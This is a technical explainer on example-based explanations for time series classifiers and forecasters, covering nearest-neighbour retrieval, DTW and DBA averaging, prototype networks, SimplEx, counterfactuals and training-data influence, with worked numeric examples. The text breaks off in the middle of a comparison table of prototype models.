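# Explaining time series models by example: prototypes, nearest neighbours and training-sample attribution

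## What it means to explain a time series model by example

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage at an electrode on a patient's chest, a city's hourly electricity demand or the vibration of a bearing in a machine. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022), a review of explanation methods, uses m for the number of time steps in a series and d for the number of values at each step. A series is univariate if it has one value per step and multivariate if it has several. Each of the parallel sequences in a multivariate series is called a channel, for instance the signal from one electrode in a hospital recording.

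Machine-learning models classify time series, forecast them and detect faults in them, often accurately but without a readable explanation of their outputs. An example-based explanation shows other series alongside the input. These may be similar past cases, typical patterns that represent many cases, or the training data that shaped the model. Readers easily confuse these three kinds of example, which support different conclusions about the model.

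### Tasks, and how a long series becomes training data

A classification model assigns a series to one of a fixed set of classes, while a forecasting model continues the series beyond the last measurement. An anomaly detection model flags stretches that depart from normal behaviour, often without labelled faults to learn from. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) name classification, forecasting and clustering as the main tasks in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* that classification is among the most widely studied.

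For example, a classifier might receive an electrocardiogram (ECG), here the voltage trace of a single heartbeat, and return "abnormal". A forecaster might receive a city's hourly electricity load for the past week and return 24 numbers, the predicted load for each hour of tomorrow.

The heartbeats come as separate items, but the load comes as one long series that the developer has to cut into windows, runs of consecutive time points that each serve as one training or test item. Suppose the record covers a year, or 8,760 hours, and each window holds 168 hours of input and the 24 hours to forecast. Sliding the window forward one hour at a time yields 8,569 training items. Neighbouring items share 191 of their 192 hours, and an hour in the middle of the year lies in 192 different windows. If the window moves a full day at a time, each such hour still lies in eight. Windows also matter when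 someone chooses what to show a person. *INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) surrounds each time point with a fixed number of points before and after it, because the significance of a single value often depends on its context.

### Scores on the input, or another series beside it

Applied to the abnormal heartbeat, feature attribution returns a relevance score for every time point in every channel, usually as a heatmap over the trace. The cardiologist learns that, say, the stretch just after the main peak weighed heavily, but not what was wrong with it. This gap is often harmless with photographs. Theissler and colleagues point out that anyone can check an explanation that highlights a rooster's comb, whereas a time series often means little without domain knowledge. They also report a small test by Hsu and colleagues, who showed two doctors the ECG stretches that an attention-based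 classifier had weighted most. The doctors saw no medical significance in them, because the highlights never covered entire intervals, which are the units in which doctors read an ECG. On a second dataset, the doctors accepted about half of the explanations. A test with two doctors and one classifier is weak evidence against attribution in general.

An example-based explanation of the same heartbeat shows another whole beat, which cardiologists have labelled abnormal. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) describes the reasoning that such an example suggests. Applied to the ECG, the reasoning is that this beat is abnormal because similar beats in the training data were abnormal.

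For the load forecast, attribution would score the past hours. García-García and Hidalgo (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, review methods of this kind, including variants that score a window of past values as a unit instead of splitting the credit among single lags. An explanation by example would instead show an earlier week with similar demand and the day that followed it, so the reader can see how demand continued.

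The example does not show why the two series count as alike. A cardiologist may notice that two beats have equally high peaks, while the model responded to their width. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, adds that people find a degree of similarity hard to judge. A cardiologist who is told that a beat lies at distance 0.5 from the input cannot know whether that is close.

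### Two ways of sorting explanations

Theissler and colleagues sort explanations of time series classifiers by how much of a series each one refers to. Time-point explanations score each measurement. Subsequence explanations pick out stretches of the series, including shapelets, which are subsequences whose presence or absence separates the classes well. Instance-based explanations refer to the whole series. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) write in *C-SHAP for time series* that most existing methods still work with points or subsequences.

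The instance-based group differs from explanation by example. It includes statistics computed over a whole series, which are not examples, and excludes prototypes of short stretches, which the scheme places under subsequences. The scheme has no branch for influential training data. The review also leaves out most nearest-neighbour classifiers, on the grounds that they rely on complex distances such as dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses one series in time to fit another.

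Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey not limited to time series, sort examples by their relation to the input and the model. A similar example is the training item closest to the input. A counterfactual is the closest item to which the model gives a different output, so for the abnormal heartbeat it would be the nearest beat that the model classifies as normal. A semi-factual is an item far from the input to which the model still gives the same output. With h for the model, x for the input and x′ for any training input, the definitions are:

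- counterfactual: the x′ with the smallest dist(x, x′) among those with h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- semi-factual: the x′ with the largest dist(x, x′) among those with h(x′) = h(x)

The semi-factual and the counterfactual are meant to lie on either side of the boundary between two classes. The formula does not ensure that the semi-factual lies in the direction of the counterfactual, so Poché and colleagues add this as a condition. Their remaining families are influential instances, prototypes and concepts. Influential instances are the training items with the greatest effect on the trained model. Prototypes are a small set that represents the data or one class. Concepts are features common to many items, such as a widened main peak, which a developer conveys by showing several beats that have it.

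These definitions fit classification best. A load forecast consists of 24 real numbers, and almost any other week in the record leads to a different forecast. Defining a counterfactual for a forecasting model therefore also requires deciding how large a difference counts.

Two more distinctions apply across the families. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the classification of a single heartbeat. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs, and a set of prototypes or a well-chosen selection of past cases can provide one. Examples can also be real or generated. Theissler and colleagues allow a prototype to be a record from the dataset or a synthetic series, such as the average of a cluster. Poché and colleagues prefer real examples, which they call natural, because they are plausible by definition and don't require a second model to produce them. They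 concede that a good real example may not exist for a given input. Averaging can also distort time series. If the peaks of several heartbeats fall at slightly different moments, their average has a lower, broader peak than any of them.

### Resemblance, computation and causation

Suppose the cardiologist sees the abnormal heartbeat next to a stored one. The display could mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that the two heartbeats are similar, that the model computes its output by comparing them, or that the output would be different if the stored heartbeat had not been in the training data.

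Two series can resemble each other whether or not there is a model. Hanawa and colleagues note that a distance between raw inputs carries no information about the model, so the nearest heartbeat stays the same if the model is replaced. Poché and colleagues therefore want the distance to depend on the model. It can be measured, for instance, in the latent space, which contains the internal vectors a network computes from its inputs. This ties the choice of example to the model, but it does not make the model work by comparing cases. Hüllermeier says that a neighbour can be shown for a model that works in some other way, in which case the neighbour search acts as a surrogate for the model. He defends this on the grounds that most learning methods tend to give similar inputs the same output. He grants that there must be exceptions, and these may be the very cases that somebody wants explained.

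The computation claim, that the model itself compares the input with examples to produce its output, holds for models designed to do so. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) describes prototype methods as producing both the prediction and the explanation by comparing the input with learned prototypes. *ProtoTSNet* (2025) uses prototypical parts, which are prototypes that represent short stretches of a series, so its explanation pairs a subsequence of the input with a stretch from the training data. The forecaster *ProtoTS* (2025) computes similarity weights from the distances between the input's internal vector and those of the prototypes, and forms the forecast from the temporal patterns attached to the prototypes.

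Explanations of this sort are ante hoc, meaning that they are part of the model's own computation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model, as when a developer searches the archive for a neighbour after the network has classified the beat. An ante hoc design guarantees that the model made a comparison, but doesn't show what the comparison was based on. The network compares internal vectors rather than the two curves the cardiologist compares, and Theissler and colleagues caution that the neural networks behind the prototypes remain unexplained.

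Causation is a claim about a different training run. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, give its simplest measure, leave-one-out influence:

influence of a training item = loss on the input after training without the item − loss on the input after training with it

The loss grows with the model's error, so a positive value means that the item helped. Measuring this value exactly requires removing the item and training again (leave-one-out retraining); influence functions estimate the change without retraining. The value can change with the architecture, the rest of the training data and even the random seed. The formula does not include similarity, so an item can influence predictions for points that look nothing like it. Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate this with points along the line y = 2x and one outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. The outlier tilts the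 fitted line so far that the line predicts all the training values poorly. An influential item also does not have to belong to the predicted class. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues that examples which tie a pattern firmly to one class also help a model to recognise members of the other.

A small made-up classifier shows how the three claims differ. An engineer takes a normal heartbeat from a textbook and fixes it in the program as a template. For each new beat, the program computes the distance from the template and returns "abnormal" if that distance exceeds a threshold. Training sets the threshold halfway between the mean distances of the normal and abnormal training beats. The normal beats lie at distances 0, 2 and 4 (the beat at 0 is a copy of the template), and the abnormal ones at 1, 6, 10 and 12. The means are 2 and 7.25, so the threshold is 4.63.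 A new beat lies at 5.5, so the program returns "abnormal".

As an explanation, the engineer could show the cardiologist any of these beats:

| Beat shown | Distance from the input | Does the program compare the input with it? | Threshold if training omits it | Output for the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike (abnormal, 6 from the template) | 0.5 | No | 4.83 | Abnormal |
| Template | 5.5 | Yes | 5.13 | Abnormal |
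| Stray (labelled abnormal, 1 from the template) | 5.6 | No | 5.67 | Normal |

The lookalike closely resembles the input, but the program never compares the two, and removing the lookalike does not change the verdict. The program uses the template to compute every output. The template does not resemble the input, and the verdict depends on that difference. Omitting the template's copy from the training set, while keeping the template in the program, does not change the verdict. The stray beat looks almost normal, and its label may be a clerical error. It lowers the abnormal mean, which lowers the threshold. Without the stray beat, the program would classify the same input as normal.

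The example also shows that causation comes in degrees. Omitting the lookalike moves the threshold slightly, so an analyst who measures the margin instead of the label would find that it has some influence. The claims can also all be true of the same beat. If a classifier copies the label of the single nearest training beat, that beat resembles the input and enters the computation, and removing it changes the answer whenever the next nearest beat has a different label.

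Hanawa and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which requires an explanation to reflect the process behind the output, from plausibility, which requires it to convince users. Of the three beats, the lookalike would probably convince the cardiologist most readily, but it reveals the least about why the program returned "abnormal". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes sources that support a language model's statement from training sources that led the model to make it. A supporting source would support the same statement from any model, while testing whether a training source led to the statement requires a comparison with a model trained without that source.

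Causal claims also depend the most on what counts as a case. A developer can't remove a generated prototype from the training set, because it was never in it. In the load record, where windows advance an hour at a time, removing one window from the middle of the year removes no data, because other windows still contain all its hours. To find out what the forecaster would predict if it had not been trained on a particular Tuesday, the developer has to drop all 215 windows that include any part of that day.

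## Nearest neighbours as explanations, and when two series count as alike

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the stored series closest to the input. The result depends on the distance measure, and two common measures for time series can select different series from the same archive.

### Point-by-point distance and warping

Euclidean distance compares two series step by step. For series x and y of m steps it is

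√[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₘ − yₘ)²]

Take a small bump a, the same bump one step earlier, b, and a flat line f at the mean of a:

- a = 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0
- b = 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0
- f = 2/3 at all six steps

Series a and b differ by 1 at four steps, so their Euclidean distance is √4 = 2.00. The squared differences between a and the flat line f add up to 3.33, which gives a distance of 1.83. A Euclidean search therefore returns f as the nearest neighbour of a, although b has exactly the same shape as a.

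Developers often rescale series before comparing them. Z-normalisation subtracts the mean of a series from each value and divides by the standard deviation, giving every series mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This removes differences in offset and gain, for instance between two electrodes with different skin contact. The flat line has standard deviation zero, so it cannot be rescaled this way, but if the program represents it by zeros, it is still closer to a (2.45) than b is (2.68). Z-normalisation also discards size, which may matter. A day with twice the usual electricity demand in every hour becomes identical to an ordinary day, and faint noise from a detached electrode becomes as large as a heartbeat.

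Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows one point to match several points of the other series. *On the number of iterations of the DBA algorithm* (Brüning, Driemel and colleagues, 2024) defines it through warping paths, which are lists of matched index pairs (i, j). A path starts by matching the first points of the two series and ends by matching their last points. From one pair to the next, each index either stays the same or advances by one. The squared differences are summed over the pairs of each path, and the path with the smallest sum determines the DTW distance. The figures below are square roots of that sum, for comparison with Euclidean distance. In a multivariate series each point is a vector, so all channels share one alignment.

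A program does not have to list all the paths. It fills a table in which D(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i points of x with the first j points of y:

D(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

The first cell is (x₁ − y₁)², and cells outside the table count as infinitely expensive. With a in the rows and b in the columns, the table is:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
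|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **1** | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **0** | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The seven zeros mark the path with the smallest total distance. It matches both leading zeros of a with the one leading zero of b, then matches the two bumps point by point, and finally matches the last zero of a with both final zeros of b. The bottom right cell gives a DTW distance of 0. The distance between a and f stays at 1.83 because no alignment can match a flat line to a peak, so a DTW search returns b.

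Without a restriction, a path can match points that lie far apart in time. Many programs therefore set a warping window, which allows a pair only if i and j differ by at most w steps. (It is unrelated to the windows that a developer cuts from a long series.) The distance is Euclidean when w = 0, and the distance between a and b is already 0 when w = 1.

### When timing is the meaning

In some tasks the reader needs to know about the shift. Suppose a and b are daily load profiles and b peaks an hour before a. An operator who must have power stations running before the peak has to tell the two days apart, but the DTW distance between them is zero. Similarly, a cardiologist may be looking for a late heartbeat, and warping can remove the delay without adding to the distance.

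Warping can also hide differences in duration. The series c = 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 is a bump whose top lasts twice as long as the top of a. Its DTW distance from a is still 0, because the single 2 in a can match both 2s in c. DTW could therefore return a beat with a widened peak as a perfect match for a normal one, even with a warping window of one step.

*Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023), a large comparison of classifiers, describes a family of methods that compute statistics over intervals at fixed positions, for cases where position matters. In light spectra of bottled alcohol, for example, the near-infrared range differs with the concentration of ethanol, while the visible range varies with the shape, label and colour of the bottle. Each position in the series is a wavelength, so warping would compare the wrong parts of the spectrum.

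Neither distance is always the right choice. A caption that describes a stored beat as "the most similar" is incomplete unless it also states whether differences in timing, duration and size counted.

### Averages that resemble no member

The same problem arises when a developer averages several series to get a typical one. The pointwise average of a and b is 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0. Its peak has dropped to 1.5 and spread over two steps, so it matches neither series. It lies at distance 1.00 from each of them under both measures, even though DTW puts a and b at distance 0 from each other. *Rock the KASBA* (2024), a paper on clustering, attributes such failures to the arithmetic mean ignoring the order of the points.

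DTW barycentre averaging (DBA), which Petitjean, Ketterlin and Gançarski introduced in 2011, averages points that correspond in shape instead of points with the same position. Brüning and colleagues describe it as a loop of two steps around a provisional average:

1. Find the cheapest warping path between each series and the provisional average.
2. Replace each point of the provisional average by the mean of all the points matched to it.

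The loop ends when the total cost stops falling. If the first provisional average is a, every point of b matches an equal value, and the result is a itself, with its full peak of 2. If the first provisional average is b, the result is b. The timing of the average's peak therefore depends on the starting point and doesn't support any conclusion.

DBA does not guarantee a good average. Brüning and colleagues point out that finding the best one exactly is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known, and that the loop may settle far from it. Even an average that is perfect by the DTW criterion can mislead. If the loop starts from the pointwise average of a and b, several warping paths tie for the lowest total distance, and choosing one of them leads to c. The peak in c is longer than the peak in either series, yet c is at DTW distance 0 from both. *Neural Time Warping For Multiple Sequence Alignment*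 (2020) reports a related fault on benchmark data: DBA averages had sharp peaks that the input series did not have. The DTW distances remained small because warping could still match these peaks to the inputs. To show someone a typical heartbeat, it is safer to use the real beat closest to the average.

### A classifier whose neighbour is its explanation

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW (1-NN DTW) stores the training series, computes the distance from the input to each one and copies the label of the closest. It needs no separate explanation method, because the neighbour a cardiologist sees is the case that supplied the label. The program can also draw the warping path as lines between the two curves to show which parts of the two beats it compared with each other.

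A cardiologist who sees a mislabelled neighbour also has a chance to notice the wrong label. *Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification via Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) counts it as a weakness that such a neighbour passes its label on to the prediction, and this does reduce accuracy. A single neighbour doesn't show how close the decision was, because the second-nearest series may have a different label and be almost as near. Showing the nearest series of each class, with their distances, would show this.

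For years few methods beat this classifier. *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016) found that many newer algorithms were no more accurate. By 2023 it had fallen behind. Middlehurst and colleagues compared five distance-based classifiers on 112 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled series, and averaged the results over 30 splits of each dataset into training and test data. Three of the five show what happens to the explanation as accuracy rises:

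| Classifier | Mean accuracy | What a full explanation would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN DTW | 75.6% | One neighbour |
| Elastic Ensemble | 81.1% | The neighbours found by 11 classifiers with different distances, and their weights |
| Proximity Forest | 83.7% | Every comparison with a stored series along one path through each tree |

The most accurate methods in the comparison, MultiROCKET+Hydra and HIVE-COTEv2, are not nearest-neighbour classifiers. A classifier that uses a single neighbour also gives no graded confidence. On log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, 1-NN DTW scored 8.81 and Proximity Forest 0.69 (lower is better).

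The method is also slow. For two series of 1,000 steps, an unrestricted DTW table has a million cells, and a plain search fills one table for each training series. *Bridging Neural Networks and Dynamic Time Warping for Adaptive Time Series Classification* (2025) nevertheless describes the method as widely used because it works well with limited data and is interpretable. The paper's own model, a trainable neural network derived from DTW, outperformed earlier approaches when labelled data were scarce.

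Cascione, Setzu and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning*, try to keep the number of comparisons small. Their PivotTree model selects a few training cases, called pivots, and builds a decision tree on the input's similarity to them. A node may test whether the similarity to one pivot exceeds a threshold, such as 0.89, or which of two pivots is closer. With the second test, users don't have to judge a similarity score. Cascione and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to understand the distance measure.

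### Neighbours in a network's latent space

For a neural network, an engineer can search for neighbours after training. Let g be the part of the network that turns an input into its last latent vector. The distance between two inputs is then

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

that is, the Euclidean distance between their latent vectors. Poché and colleagues credit Caruana and colleagues with the suggestion, which dates from 1999.

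Hanawa and colleagues tested whether neighbours chosen in this way depend on the network. They ranked the training items by latent distance from an input, once with a trained network and once with a randomly initialised one, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings. On average, the latent neighbour belonged to the predicted class in 88% of cases, compared with 62% for the raw neighbour.

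In another test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained the models on those. The latent neighbour came from the same original class as the input in 63% of cases, about as often as the raw neighbour (64%). These experiments used images, texts and tables, not time series. If the pattern carries over to heartbeats, the latent neighbour of an abnormal beat will usually be abnormal too, but quite possibly because of a different disorder.

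A latent neighbour may also look nothing like the input. Suppose the last latent vector of a very poor heartbeat classifier contains only the mean of the series. The series a, b and f all have mean 2/3, so the latent distances between them are zero and the classifier must give all three the same output. A cardiologist who sees the flat line f as the neighbour of the beat a will find the explanation absurd, but it reveals that the classifier cannot distinguish a heartbeat from a flat line. The series b ties with f as the nearest neighbour, and showing b instead would have hidden this fault because b looks like a.

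So a neighbour unlike the input can explain a prediction, but only under certain conditions. Latent distances are seldom zero in practice, but if the network computes its scores as a linear function of the last latent vector, as many networks do, a small latent distance guarantees a small difference in scores. However, Poché and colleagues warn that the nearest item can be far away where training data are sparse, and that the model may even give it a different prediction. An engineer should therefore compare the distance with typical distances in the archive, and the model's output for the neighbour with its output for the input.

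If both checks succeed, the neighbour shows that the network computes nearly the same thing for two series that a person would consider different. Without a further experiment, the viewer can only guess at what the two series have in common. In the example, the engineer could add a bump to f while holding its mean constant, which would leave the latent vector unchanged, and then raise the whole line, which would change the vector.

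### Mixtures and votes of stored cases

A single neighbour seldom reproduces the input's latent vector exactly. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, approximate it with a mixture of several. Their method, SimplEx, starts from a set of reference cases called the corpus, which the user can choose freely. If h is the latent vector of the input and h₁ to h_C are those of the corpus, SimplEx looks for weights that minimise

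‖h − (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_C h_C)‖

where no weight is negative and all of them add up to 1. The distance that remains is the residual. The method requires a linear last layer, so that the same weights also combine the outputs. If the residual is negligible, an engineer could report that a load forecast equals 60% of the network's forecast for one past week plus 40% of its forecast for another. SimplEx also scores each time step of each corpus series by how far it moves the latent vector towards that of the input, which gives the viewer a hint of why the series was relevant.

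The paper's time series tests use only synthetic data. Crabbé and colleagues generated series in which each value depends on the previous two plus noise, and trained a recurrent network to forecast the next value. SimplEx approximated the latent vectors and the forecasts more accurately than averages of nearest neighbours did. The researchers then added series from a second process that oscillates. Ranking all the series by residual identified the oscillating ones better than the alternative methods did. A large residual can therefore indicate that no combination of the reference cases accounts for the input.

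The weights are hard to interpret because several sets of weights may fit equally well. Crabbé and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which h₃ lies midway between h₁ and h₂. The vector 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ then also equals 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₃, so the user might see the second case or the third, depending on where the optimiser stops. They prove that the weights are unique if no corpus vector is a combination of the others with weights that sum to one, which limits the corpus to one more case than the latent space has dimensions. Their recurrent network has 100 latent dimensions, so the limit is 101 cases, but the corpus in the oscillation test has 1,000 series. Overlapping windows probably make the problem worse, since windows that share nearly all their hours tend to have nearly the same latent vector, and weight can move between them with almost no change in the fit.

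The weights also do not measure influence on training. On images of handwritten digits, Crabbé and colleagues took the cases ranked most helpful by influence functions and used the influence scores as mixture weights, but the resulting mixtures approximated the latent vectors poorly. The cases that best reconstruct an input's latent vector evidently differ from those with the greatest estimated effect on the network's output, or at least contribute in different proportions.

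Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, change the model instead of explaining it afterwards. They train a network as usual, keep its latent vectors, and replace its last step with a simpler classifier, the wrapper, that decides from training cases. When the wrapper is nearest neighbours, the k training cases closest in latent space vote on the label, and those k cases fully explain the vote. The other versions they tried use the cases in one leaf of a decision tree or in one cluster.

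The nearest-neighbour wrapper changed accuracy by less than 1% on two text classification datasets with three language models. Its construction is not specific to text, so a developer could apply it to an ECG network, but the experiments do not establish that accuracy would be preserved. Su and colleagues emphasise that the explanation is faithful to the wrapper and not to the original network, whose predictions can differ. An engineer who keeps using the original network for predictions but displays the wrapper's neighbours is therefore still doing post hoc retrieval. As with prototype models, the network that produces the latent vectors remains unexplained.

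Su and colleagues also looked for sets of training cases whose removal reverses the label. For the nearest-neighbour wrapper, they found one for every test input. The median set contained 211 cases on the first dataset and about 78 on the second. The sets are this large because other cases with the same label move up when the closest ones are removed. A few displayed neighbours can therefore fully account for the vote but leave out many of the cases that the label depends on. The researchers held the latent vectors fixed, although the network had learned them from all the data, including the removed cases. The test therefore shows how removal affects the vote, but not how it would affect a newly trained system.

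### The nearest case of another class

A neighbour from the predicted class supports the prediction. The nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest training series from any other class, shows what would have to be different for the prediction to change, though it may also differ from the input in many irrelevant ways. Poché and colleagues report the view that counterfactual explanations in machine learning developed from nearest unlike neighbours.

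*Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) presents Native Guide, a method that builds a counterfactual from the input's nearest unlike neighbour. It scores time points by their importance to the classifier, then copies the most important stretch of the neighbour into the same position in the input. If the predicted class does not change, the method lengthens the stretch and tries again, copying the whole neighbour in the worst case. A variant uses a weighted form of DBA to move the neighbour gradually towards the input.

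Copying real values from one series into another may produce an unrealistic series. Suppose a classifier returns "early" when the first three values of a series add up to at least 3, and "on time" otherwise. Series a is on time, and its nearest unlike neighbour is b. Copying step 3 from b raises the sum from 1 to 2, which is not enough to change the class. Copying steps 2 and 3 raises it to 3, and the class changes. The result is 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, which is the long bump c again and resembles neither an early peak nor an on-time one.

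Delaney and colleagues tested how often this matters on five UCR datasets. They compared Native Guide with a method by Wachter and colleagues that freely adjusts the input values until the class changes, and ran four detectors of atypical series on the results. On the ECG data, the detectors flagged between 2% and 26% of the series from Native Guide and between 22% and 50% of those from the Wachter method. Native Guide also did better in most of the other comparisons, though one detector flagged its series more often on a dataset of hand movements. The detectors' results varied widely. On one simulated dataset, one detector flagged none of Native Guide's series and another flagged half. No cardiologists or other users took part in the experiments, so the flagging rates are only a proxy for what an expert would accept.

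Native Guide changes the input but not the trained classifier. It uses the neighbour only as a source of values, and training the classifier without that neighbour might not change the prediction.

Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026), in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, object that copying stretches can cause abrupt breaks, so they adjust all values gradually instead. Their objective rewards a change of class and small changes to the input, and it pulls the series towards its ten nearest neighbours in the target class, as measured by a smooth version of DTW. On eight datasets, the method changed the class in at least 97.5% of cases. On seven of them, its counterfactuals were closer to real series of the target class than those of the two methods it was compared with, neither of which was Native Guide. Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected,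 since their objective contains nearly the same distance as the evaluation. Their method also made larger changes to the input, on one dataset more than six times as large in total as those of one of the other methods. Because DTW tolerates moderate shifts in time, the pull towards the neighbours does too, and only the penalty on changing the input keeps a peak in its place.

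## Prototypes that stand for whole series in classifiers

A prototype network compares each input with a small, fixed set of learned points, often ten to thirty, and computes the class from the distances. A person can therefore review all the possible explanations in advance, which nobody can do for a nearest-neighbour search because it can return any series in the archive. In the original design each prototype stands for a whole input, whereas in *ProtoTSNet* each stands for a short stretch of a series.

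### From a heartbeat to a class score

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, introduced the standard architecture for images. It has four parts:

1. An encoder turns the input x into a latent vector z.
2. A prototype layer holds m vectors, p₁ to pₘ, and computes the squared Euclidean distance from z to each of them.
3. A linear layer multiplies each distance by one weight per class and adds up the results. The softmax function then converts the class scores into probabilities.
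4. A decoder turns latent vectors back into inputs. It plays no part in classifying a new input, but it lets a developer display a prototype as an image or a curve.

Training adjusts all of these parts together, including the prototype vectors.

Suppose a heartbeat consists of 200 voltages, which the encoder reduces to z = (2, 1). The network has three prototypes. Two of them look like normal beats when decoded, and one looks abnormal. With invented weights, the calculation is:

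| Prototype | Squared distance from z | Weight for "normal" | Weight for "abnormal" | Added to "normal" | Added to "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A, at (0, 1) | 4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Normal B, at (1, 3) | 5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Abnormal, at (2, 2) | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Class score | | | | −2.5 | 0.4 |

The softmax function turns these scores into a 95% probability of "abnormal". The weights have the same pattern of signs that Li and colleagues found in a network for handwritten digits. Each prototype in that network usually had a strongly negative weight for the class it resembled, so a large distance from the prototype lowered that class's score.

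The network classifies the beat as abnormal because it lies far from the two normal prototypes. "Abnormal" leads by 2.9 points. The distances from the normal prototypes add 2.0 and 1.5 points to that lead, and the distance from the abnormal prototype subtracts 0.6. Even for a beat at zero distance from the abnormal prototype, that prototype would add nothing to the lead. The caption "abnormal, because it is close to the abnormal prototype" would therefore be wrong, and a display of only the nearest prototype would leave out the normal ones.

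Squared distances can also make the classifier almost certain about inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. If the encoder maps a burst of electrode noise to (10, 11), the squared distances are 200, 145 and 145, and the probability of "abnormal" is practically 100%. The digit network limits this effect because its encoder keeps every latent coordinate between 0 and 1.

ProSeNet, the model in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019), uses a different formula. It converts each squared distance d² into a similarity, exp(−d²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones, and it allows no negative weights. For the heartbeat above, the three similarities are 0.018, 0.007 and 0.368. Suppose the normal prototypes have weights of 5 and 4 for "normal", the abnormal one has a weight of 6 for "abnormal", and the other weights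 are zero. The scores are then 0.12 for "normal" and 2.21 for "abnormal", which gives an 89% probability of "abnormal". Nearly all of the winning margin now comes from the abnormal prototype, so the simple caption would be correct. For the burst of noise, all three similarities are practically zero, so each class gets a probability of 50%.

### What each term of the loss does

Li and colleagues train the network by minimising a sum of four terms:

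L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

The three λ values set the relative importance of the terms, which are:

- E, the classification loss: the mean of −log(probability of the correct class) over the training inputs
- R, the reconstruction loss: the mean of ‖decode(encode(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖² over the training inputs
- R₁, which pulls each prototype towards some input: the mean over all prototypes of the smallest ‖pⱼ − encode(xᵢ)‖² for any training input xᵢ
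- R₂, which pulls each input towards some prototype: the mean over all training inputs of the smallest ‖encode(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖² for any prototype pⱼ

Without E, nothing would train the weights of the linear layer, because they appear in no other term. The network would learn to group similar heartbeats but not to tell normal from abnormal ones. Without R, nothing would train the decoder, so a developer could not display the prototypes as curves. The loss would also penalise the encoder less for discarding differences within a class. The encoder could map all normal beats to almost the same point, which would make R₁ and R₂ small and leave the classes easy to separate.

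Li and colleagues used images of cars to show what R₁ and R₂ do. When they dropped R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars, because nothing kept the prototype vectors in the part of the latent space where the decoder had learned to produce realistic output. When they dropped R₂, several prototypes became similar to one another and the set no longer covered the data.

For time series, Ghods and Cook (2022), in *PIP*, measured the effect on classification error. Their network has the same kinds of loss term, but its decoder produces a sketch of the class, for instance a drawing for "walking upstairs", instead of a curve. They averaged the test error over ten random initialisations:

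| Dataset | All terms | Without R₁ | Without R₂ | Without the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activities, 6 classes | 10.2% | 10.3% | 53.8% | 10.7% |
| Car faults, 2 classes | 15.5% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 16.3% |
| Spoken Arabic digits, 10 classes | 4.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

An error of 48% on two classes is close to guessing, and it was the same in every run, which suggests that the network assigned all the series to one class. On the activity data, the error without R₂ varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. R₁ and R₂ can therefore be necessary for training to work at all, as well as for readable prototypes, although the size of the effect depends on the dataset. Removing the decoder reduced accuracy only slightly, so the classifier mostly doesn't need it, and its main use is to let people view the prototypes.

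### Prototype networks for time series

Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, applied the architecture to medical recordings, and ProSeNet followed in the same year. A recent successor is PDFTime, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*. The accuracies from 2019 are of historical interest, and the different datasets rule out a ranking. The last column is more informative, since it shows what each design gained or lost against a close relative:

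| Model | Data | Prototypes | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gee and colleagues | ECG segments from preterm infants, 3 classes | 10 | 93.1% | 92.1% without the diversity term |
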